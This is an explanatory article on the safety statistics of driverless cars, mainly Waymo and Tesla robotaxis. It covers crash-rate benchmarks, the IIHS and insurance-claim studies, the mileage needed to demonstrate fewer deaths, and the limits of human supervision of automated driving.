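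By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
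|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

For the top three rows Waymo gives only the differences, as percentages and as numbers of crashes, and the counts follow from those.

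### How much could be luck?

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the estimated reduction is uncertain. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for the long-run average over that distance. That is 1% to 15% of the human benchmark of 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The same calculation for the 183 injury crashes gives a narrower range, 79% to 85%.

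Luck therefore can't explain the gap, but these ranges don't account for error in the benchmark, which is only an estimate. The count of three serious crashes could also grow, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury. If it can't get the report in time, it leaves the case out as "unknown". If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

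The results have been stable. In February, Fortune (2026) reported reductions of 91% in serious-injury crashes and 80% in injury crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% and 82%, respectively, over the first 220 million miles, to the end of March. This stability is less reassuring than it would be if the results were separate, because each release includes all the miles in the one before. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would still have been 79%, and few readers would have noticed the increase.

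### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis operate. They leave out crashes on freeways and divide the number that remain by the miles people drive on the other roads.

Comparisons between driverless taxi fleets and human drivers should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record covers only its own vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles for every million miles driven. Comparing a fleet with the lower number makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.8 times as high as it is.

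Waymo's researchers also correct the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Since the recorded crashes are then only 68% of the total, the researchers raise the human rate by about 47%. They don't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city.

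The last step adjusts for where in each city the taxis drive. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with 6.5, the average people would have if they drove that much downtown. If the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 43% below the plain average and 69% below the adjusted one.

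The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on knowing how far people drive in each small part of a city. Crashes are recorded by police, but mileage is estimated, and if the estimate for a busy district is too low, the human crash rate there comes out too high. The mileage figures are also annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, which would bias the comparison against a fleet that drives more at night than people do.

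### San Francisco and the other cities

The table shows Waymo's injury figures beside those from the July 2026 IIHS study, which covers an earlier period and a wider range of crashes.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's reduction, to June 2026 | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
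| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% more crashes |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the difference in Waymo's results between cities therefore comes from the benchmark. Waymo's cars have a higher injury rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but San Francisco shows a larger percentage reduction because its human benchmark is higher.

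San Francisco also has a large effect on the total, with 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes in the benchmark. If the benchmark rate there were no higher than in Los Angeles, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would still leave Waymo's cars with 60% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. This test is deliberately harsh, because San Francisco is harder to drive in than most of Los Angeles.

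The same change to the San Francisco benchmark hardly matters for serious injuries. The expected number of crashes would fall from 58 to about 38, and the actual number, three, would still be 92% lower.

### What IIHS found

Researchers at IIHS, which insurers fund, collected the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no actual crash had occurred. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

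Only 22% passed this test. At the time, companies had to report even very small bumps, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, so most of the crashes in a count of all filings are minor. In Waymo's more recent data, 41% of collisions between vehicles or with objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The 68% reduction implies that people would have had about 200. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75%. In Austin, where Waymo began limited service only in 2024, the sample was so small that one fewer crash would probably have turned the 4% increase into a decrease.

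The 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% mostly because it includes crashes that caused only property damage. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%. Waymo's own researchers saw the same pattern in the cars' first 7.1 million miles, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. One likely reason is that other drivers can still cause minor collisions with a car that is driving safely.

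IIHS probably understated Waymo's advantage in one respect. It counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report, but only the human crashes that people actually reported. Some drivers leave crashes unreported to protect their insurance premiums. If a fifth of the human crashes that should have been in police records were missing, the reduction would be 74%, not 68%.

San Francisco is harder to reconcile, because 35% and 90% are far apart. Part of the gap comes from the minor crashes and the earlier period, and part may come from the human mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, uses regional mileage figures. If those figures give quieter streets more weight than Waymo's adjustment does, people will look safer. Nobody has published a calculation that separates these causes, so the size of Waymo's advantage in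 San Francisco remains uncertain, though there seems to be little doubt that it has one.

The IIHS study checks Waymo's methods more than its data. The researchers sorted the crash descriptions themselves, but Waymo wrote those descriptions and supplied the mileage used to calculate crash rates.

### Insurance claims

Liability insurance claims track blame more closely than crash counts do. If a car injures someone or damages their property, that person can claim against the car's insurance, but a driver who runs into the back of a stopped taxi generally can't claim against the taxi's. Claims also don't depend on anyone calling the police.

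Di Lillo and colleagues studied 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, in work led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration. Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that they found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. That is 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in the same areas.

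The injury result is based on two claims, where human drivers would have had about 25, so the true reduction could be as low as 71%. Injured people can also take months or years to claim, so recent driving can look safer than it will once those claims are filed.

The age of the cars explains very little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, and newer cars often have automatic emergency braking and other aids. But when the study compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

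### Which crashes disappear

Collisions between vehicles at intersections account for almost half of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. Often someone runs a red light or turns across oncoming traffic. Waymo had 15 of these injury collisions, compared with 404 in the benchmark. It also had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 in the benchmark.

Rear-end crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did, and that other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. This is evidence against the worry that driverless cars brake so erratically that people keep hitting them, at least for Waymo's fleet. If false alarms were causing many rear-end crashes, other vehicles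 should have run into Waymo's cars more often.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the share of crashes that belongs to each type, a method that needs no mileage data and so could include every company that files with NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for people, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56% as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For people the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

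The share of crashes of each type can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares. But the shares fit Waymo's figures, in which intersections account for 8% of its injury crashes and 39% of human drivers'.

Jang's paper is a single-author preprint in which a language model sorted the written descriptions. The model's crash type was correct in 74% of the cases Jang could check. Its classifications also tended to reflect the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the form's entries for points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on those entries instead of the descriptions. Human readers might be swayed in the same way, so the IIHS study also calls for some caution, because its researchers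 worked from company descriptions too.

### Empty cars

Driverless cars have lower injury rates partly because some are empty when they crash. In Jang's comparison, which included 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car and 14% of those without, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

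If every Waymo crash had carried the same injury risk as the crashes of occupied cars in Jang's study, the company would have had roughly 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72% fewer than the benchmark. This adjustment is crude, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

Waymo answers this objection with its airbag figures. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists don't depend much on passengers either. Empty cars probably produce some of the effect, but these figures are good evidence that they don't produce all of it.

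The airbag figures also don't account for the extra driving that empty cars do. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no rider, so each passenger mile takes about 1.9 miles of driving, compared with one mile for someone driving their own car. Applying the California share to the whole fleet gives about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger miles, against 3.8 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 66%. That figure is more appropriate for someone who would otherwise drive their own car. For someone choosing between Waymo and a human-driven taxi, which also travels some miles empty, the figure per mile driven is more appropriate.

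### Average drivers and careful ones

Koopman has long argued that the average human driver is too low a standard, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Missy Cummings has compared driverless taxis with human ride-hailing drivers instead of the general public. Both ask whether a Waymo car is safer than a driver people would choose to ride with.

Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the rate properly. Police reports often show whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but not how many miles drunk drivers travel without crashing. There are also no public crash and mileage records for ride-hailing drivers that would allow the same comparison across crash types. This is true, but it leaves the question open.

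To match Waymo's injury rate, a careful driver would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average, including crashes that other people cause. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than they do, and 90% fewer serious ones. Sobriety and attention alone seem unlikely to close the gap, because a careful driver can't do much about being hit from behind at a red light, and 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions.

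Cummings and Koopman have a stronger case when they ask for more of the underlying evidence. Anyone can download Waymo's crash list and repeat its calculations, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. But Waymo employees wrote those papers, and outsiders can't inspect the vehicle logs behind the mileage. A mistaken choice in the benchmark is more plausible than concealment, because Waymo would be taking a large legal risk if it hid an injury crash from NHTSA. The agreement with IIHS on injury crashes makes a large mistake less likely.

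### What nobody has measured

Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a fair test, so the 82% figure can't be used to defend the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, but a mistake at freeway speed can do far more damage.

The figures also leave out everything that ends without a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus. In a large enough fleet, behaviour like that should lead to injuries and show up in the rate, but this can take a long time because such injuries are rare.

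The comparison also leaves out crashes that a car helps cause without being in the collision. If a Waymo car stops in an odd place and two other vehicles crash while avoiding it, that crash isn't counted. The human benchmark has the same gap, because police records usually list only the vehicles that made contact. The comparison is therefore consistent, but it would still understate the risk of driverless cars relative to human drivers if they disrupt other traffic more often than people do.

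Nearly all the usable evidence comes from Waymo. The IIHS study included 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for either company because it had no mileage data for them. Baidu's fleet has driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, but mostly in China, where it doesn't file American crash reports. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but hardly any for driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied.

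IIHS also warns that its method can't keep up with the fast-growing number of driverless cars, because researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand. IIHS wants a national system that collects mileage along with crashes.

### Tesla's record

Tesla's taxis should be considered separately because they have driven far fewer miles and Tesla counts differently. NHTSA had 43 crash reports for them by mid-November, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide. Tesla says its cars injured nobody in the 3.11 million miles they had driven without safety staff by 18 October.

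Dividing the 43 reported crashes by the 3.11 million miles would give a meaningless rate, because the reports include crashes with a safety monitor on board and crashes from 2025, while the mileage excludes both. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of many of the earlier crashes as confidential, as Fortune reported in February. Without them, nobody can do what IIHS did and separate the real crashes from the scratches. The early 2026 headlines about Tesla's taxis crashing four times as often as people were no better founded than the company's own claims.

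Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbags and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance. It reports zero of each. If the true average were 9.1 injury crashes, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−9.1), or about 1 in 9,000, so the injury result appears strong. The pedestrian and cyclist result is very weak evidence, because human drivers would also have no such collisions over that distance 59% of the time.

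But the injury count includes only collisions in which the Tesla made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes a crash that this excludes, in which a vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a Tesla taxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in one of the other vehicles went to hospital. The Tesla did nothing wrong, but Waymo counts anyone's injury in a crash that involves contact with its car, so by Waymo's rules Tesla would have at least one injury crash. If that were the only one, the reduction against Tesla's estimate of 9.1 could be anywhere from about 39% to nearly 100%.

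Tesla's estimate of 9.1 may be too high for a count restricted in this way. It equals 2.9 crashes per million miles, not far below the 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. Waymo's figure covers every injury crash a driver is involved in, regardless of who hit whom. If Tesla's estimate does too, the company is comparing all of human drivers' injury crashes with only some of its own.

Most of Tesla's mileage is also recent and from one city. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that the company had driven only 380,000 miles without safety staff by 22 July, so almost 90% of the total came in the next three months. About two-thirds of the total was in Austin, and only 113,000 miles were in rain. NHTSA is looking into reports of the cars speeding near schools, none of which involved a collision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi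 Tesla*.

Tesla's taxis may well be safer than the average driver on the slow streets where they operate, but it is too early to tell whether they are as safe as Waymo's. At Waymo's injury rate in Austin, a fleet would average about 1.6 injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, with about a one-in-five chance of having none.

On 2 December Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. The live counter on Tesla's safety page stood at 3.64 million on 25 October and was rising by about 75,000 miles a day. To reach 10 million on driverless miles alone, the fleet would have had to average more than twice that pace for the next five weeks. That is possible, since Tesla was expanding quickly, but the new total may include miles with a person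 watching.

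## How many miles would it take to know whether they kill fewer people?

Even if all 10 million of Tesla's autonomous miles had been driverless, the absence of a death would prove very little. At the latest US rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 0.1 deaths over that distance and have none about 90% of the time.

Over the 271.3 million rider-only miles Waymo has driven, human drivers would be expected to have about a thousand injury crashes, but the US death rate implies only about three deaths. With so few expected deaths, a single fatal crash can change whether Waymo appears to kill fewer people than human drivers do.

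### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile on average, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. This chance is 5% when *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/*n*, the fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a death. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the rate, though the true rate may be far lower.

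In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives their result, 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

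RAND's "Driving to Safety" concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, but mostly as taxis, so the evidence came after the decision to put them into service.

A record with deaths in it needs more miles to support the same claim. These figures come from the Poisson distribution:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million |
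|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 711 million | 2.86 |

Showing that a fleet is *safer* than people can take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, or 215 billion miles if its rate were 5% lower. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

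Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, though a growing fleet would reach that total sooner.

A large improvement is easier to detect. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, few enough to show that its rate was lower. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027 even without growing.

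The human death rate has also changed over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At a rate of 1.02, the distance driverless cars would need to drive without a death rises to 294 million miles.

### Why the national rate is a poor yardstick

At the latest national death rate, 271.3 million miles would result in 2.8 deaths, or 3.0 at the rate for all of 2025. But Waymo's miles are from city streets, and the national rate covers every kind of road. Excluding freeways would raise the human rate because they have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, while excluding rural roads would lower it because they are deadlier than urban ones. The national rate also includes motorcyclists, who in Kalra and Paddock's data died about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall.

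Waymo advises against using a national average for this reason. Its human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. If the human death rate on Waymo's streets were half the national rate, human drivers would have no deaths over this distance about 25% of the time, so a clean record would be unremarkable. If it were double, they would have none about 0.4% of the time, and the same record would be close to conclusive evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

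Waymo has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes but doesn't yet compare its own record with them, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

### The deaths so far

After a crash in Denver in late August 2026, the local newspaper Westword put the total number of fatal collisions involving Waymo cars at three. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), published on 5 October, gave the same total. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the collisions, and all three of its cars were empty.

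In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind in standstill traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Waymo's report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, describes a pile-up that killed someone in one of the vehicles, along with a domestic animal. Five other people were injured.

In Tempe, at about 1:30 a.m. on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning right. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Less than a second later another car hit the rider, and its driver fled. The motorcyclist died in hospital.

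The third death was in Dallas on the night of 7 August 2026. Police said a car hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

Two other crashes could add to the count, because the news reports appeared soon after each one and someone may have died later. In Los Angeles in July, according to Waymo, a driver hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into a Waymo car. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reported no death. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash involving two Waymo cars on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* identifies that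 person as the driver who ran into one of the stationary Waymo cars.

### Involved in a death, or the cause of one

Only the San Francisco and Tempe deaths should be counted with the 271.3 million miles, because the Dallas crash happened after June and in a city that the total doesn't include.

Waymo cars have therefore been involved in two deaths in total. The human benchmark for comparison has to count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes, as it does for injuries. Fatal crashes in the United States involve about one and a half vehicles on average, so human drivers covering the same distance would be involved in roughly four. Waymo's count is half that, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have two or fewer about 24% of the time.

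On the evidence so far, Waymo cars have caused no deaths. The ordinary death rate is a more suitable comparison here because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. If human drivers caused all 2.8 expected deaths, a fleet that drove as safely as people would have a 6% chance of causing none. But some deaths are nobody's fault or the pedestrian's, and if drivers caused four-fifths of the expected deaths, that chance would be 11%. Even this count, the most favourable to Waymo, falls a little short of the usual 95% standard.

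The count of caused deaths also depends on who decides what a cause is. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes, which it calls a legal determination. A car can contribute to a crash without being legally at fault. In the Denver crash, a driver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped Waymo car. Both drivers claimed the Waymo car had stopped for no reason, while the company said it had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely, Westword reports, but the citation doesn't show whether most human drivers would have stopped there.

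Still, ignoring fault entirely would be misleading. Of the 186 Los Angeles County crashes that Waymo had reported in 2026 by early October, 82 happened while its car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that researchers end the trial early. He also quotes an author of a book on driverless cars, who objects that a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. But patients die in trials of successful cancer drugs too, so the deaths need to be compared with those in a control group. The neurosurgeon's argument is also incomplete, because Waymo's results may be striking enough to end a trial early for injuries, but not for deaths.

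### Old software and new places

More miles will narrow the statistical range, but the software changes while those miles are being driven. Jang points out that human drivers as a group change slowly, whereas each software release can change the risk abruptly. A release can make a car worse at something, as when some Waymo cars drove past school buses after an August 2025 update.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for a reliable result. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but using it to judge the current software means assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. If a release had driven only the 50 million miles from April to June, without a single death, the upper limit on its death rate would still be 6 per 100 million miles, almost six times the national rate.

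One alternative is to combine the miles with what engineers knew before the car was released. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, describes research that does this. It calls the approach more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, since nobody would launch a car without other evidence that it was safe. But it also warns that the final confidence in the car's safety depends heavily on how confident engineers were before its release.

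How much a death-free record proves to people depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. In an invented example, the software causes either 0.2 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. An engineer who starts out 80% sure of the lower rate will be 96% sure after 100 million miles without a death, while a sceptic who starts at 20% will only reach 60%. Both have seen the same record, so their remaining disagreement is about the car's design and testing.

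The miles also come from a narrow range of places. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of the 271.3 million miles, though Waymo served 15 cities by October 2026. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. None of the five cities in the record gets appreciable snow, so the record provides almost no evidence of how the cars would handle a Denver winter.

Rare conditions are hard to judge even when the record includes them. If Waymo had driven 1% of its miles in fog, that would be 2.7 million miles. Even with no deaths in fog, the upper limit on the death rate there would be about 110 per 100 million miles, roughly a hundred times the national rate for all conditions, and more miles in clear weather would not lower it.

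### What could stand in for deaths

Because deaths are so rare, researchers look for something more frequent to count. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a safety engineer replied to the RAND report by suggesting they count crashes. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when no person is driving. On his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each.

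A drop in crashes means a similar drop in deaths only if each crash is about as likely to kill as before. If a fleet has 80% fewer crashes but each is five times as likely to kill someone, it causes just as many deaths. Airbags inside the car also don't protect pedestrians.

Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is the best indirect evidence available, because serious injuries are closer to deaths than minor crashes are. But deaths may not have fallen as much. If Waymo's expected number of fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, from about four to 0.2, the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be only about 2%. If the true reduction is 85%, which is possible given the small numbers, the chance is 12%. The crashes that remain may be unusually deadly, because a car waiting in traffic can't do much about a speeding driver behind it, but two deaths are too few to tell.

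To estimate a death rate from simulation, engineers have to know how often each dangerous situation occurs and how likely the car is to kill someone in it. Suppose they simulate everything they can think of and get 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, but overlook one situation that occurs every 10 million miles and is fatal one time in ten. The missed situation adds one death per 100 million miles, which puts the car above the human rate. Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler can miss situations in the same way, because they start from crashes that people had.

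Staged tests use real cars, usually with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. The rule of three applies here too, so a car that passes the same test 300 times in a row has a 95% upper limit of 1% on its failure rate. If that situation came up once every 100,000 miles on the road, a 1% failure rate would mean 10 failures per 100 million miles. Some of those would be fatal, so 300 perfect runs can't rule out a car more dangerous than human drivers. The result also assumes that the software responds to the dummy as it would to a person and that its maker hasn't tuned it to the test.

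Near misses, such as hard braking or passing very close to a cyclist, are far more common than crashes. To estimate deaths from them, researchers have to assume a fixed ratio of near misses to deaths that is the same for machines as for people. That seems doubtful. A car that measures distance precisely might pass close to a cyclist at little risk, while a car that never detected the cyclist might not log a near miss at all. Researchers who rely on the car's own logs may therefore fail to count the most dangerous misses, though outside observers or independent sensors could catch some of them.

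## Does a human supervisor make an automated car safer?

No company can test-drive enough miles to prove its software safe before launch, so the natural precaution is to have a person watch the machine drive and take over if the software misses something. Psychologists had found reasons to doubt that this would work long before anyone sold a car that could steer itself.

### Why watching is hard

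In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about the people who run automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than the operators, then ask the operators to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operators' skills fade because they rarely use them, yet they need more skill than before when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong. They also need time to find out what has been happening. A driver taking over on a motorway, for example,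 needs to know about the lorry in the next lane and the motorcyclist who was in the mirror a moment ago.

Researchers have measured, mostly in simulators, how long drivers take to resume control. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 of these studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel to steer steadily again.

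At 65 miles an hour a car covers 29 metres each second, so it travels about 87 metres during a 3-second takeover. Suppose a lorry has stopped 120 metres ahead, and the car can slow by 7 metres per second every second. A driver who has been steering and reacts in 1.5 seconds stops with 16 metres to spare. A supervisor who needs 3 seconds to take over has only 33 metres left to brake in, and hits the lorry at about 44 miles an hour.

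The example understates the supervisor's difficulty because it starts the clock when the lorry comes into view. In most takeover experiments, an alarm prompts the driver to act, but a driver-assistance system that has missed a hazard may give no alarm. In the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's system either warned the driver just before impact or failed to detect the problem.

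Better software can make a human supervisor less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early system needs the driver to take over every 10 miles. The driver stays busy and misses only one failure in 1,000, so a failure goes unhandled every 10,000 miles. A later version needs the driver only every 1,000 miles, but the driver is bored and misses one failure in 20, so a failure goes unhandled every 20,000 miles. The software fails one-hundredth as often, but unhandled failures fall only by half. If the driver missed one failure in five, a failure would go unhandled every 5,000 miles, which is twice as often as with the old software.

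Google saw this boredom in its own staff in 2013, when it let employees commute using an automated highway-driving system they had to supervise. Cameras in the cars caught some of them napping, putting on make-up or using their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that this was why the company had given up on driver assistance and aimed for cars that needed no supervisor.

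### Driver assistance and crash rates

The best-studied systems are older ones from Nissan and BMW. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurance claims, at first concluded from early data that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes (HLDI, 2019).

Later results were disappointing. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further. BMW's system did not bring a statistically significant reduction either.

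The results for the Nissans looked better in police reports. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer. But Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. The differences were also largest in the dark, and the cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have decent headlights, so headlights probably explain some of the gap.

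Neither set of records shows whether the system was on when a car crashed, so a modest benefit could be hidden in the data. The cars were also five to eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. In a 2023 field study of Cadillac drivers, LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than with manual driving in similar conditions. That is mildly encouraging, though hard braking is only a rough stand-in for crashes.

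Automatic emergency braking, in which the person drives and the machine monitors, has much better evidence behind it than human supervision of an automated car. The machine doesn't get bored, and the driver already has both hands on the wheel and knows what is in the next lane.

If a person must supervise the car, the car can check that they are watching. In 2024 IIHS rated how well 14 driver assistance systems did this. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), only Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable. Two others were marginal, and the rest, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, were poor. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a test in which the driver looked away and held a foam block in both hands. Teammate began visible and audible alerts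 after 4 seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems did not give both kinds of alert within 15 seconds, the time a car at 65 miles an hour takes to cover 436 metres. Full Self-Driving did fairly well on this test despite its poor overall rating.

Such checks do catch inattentive drivers. In an older IIHS survey reported by CBT News, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and locked them out because they weren't paying attention.

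### Tesla's drivers and the Benavides verdict

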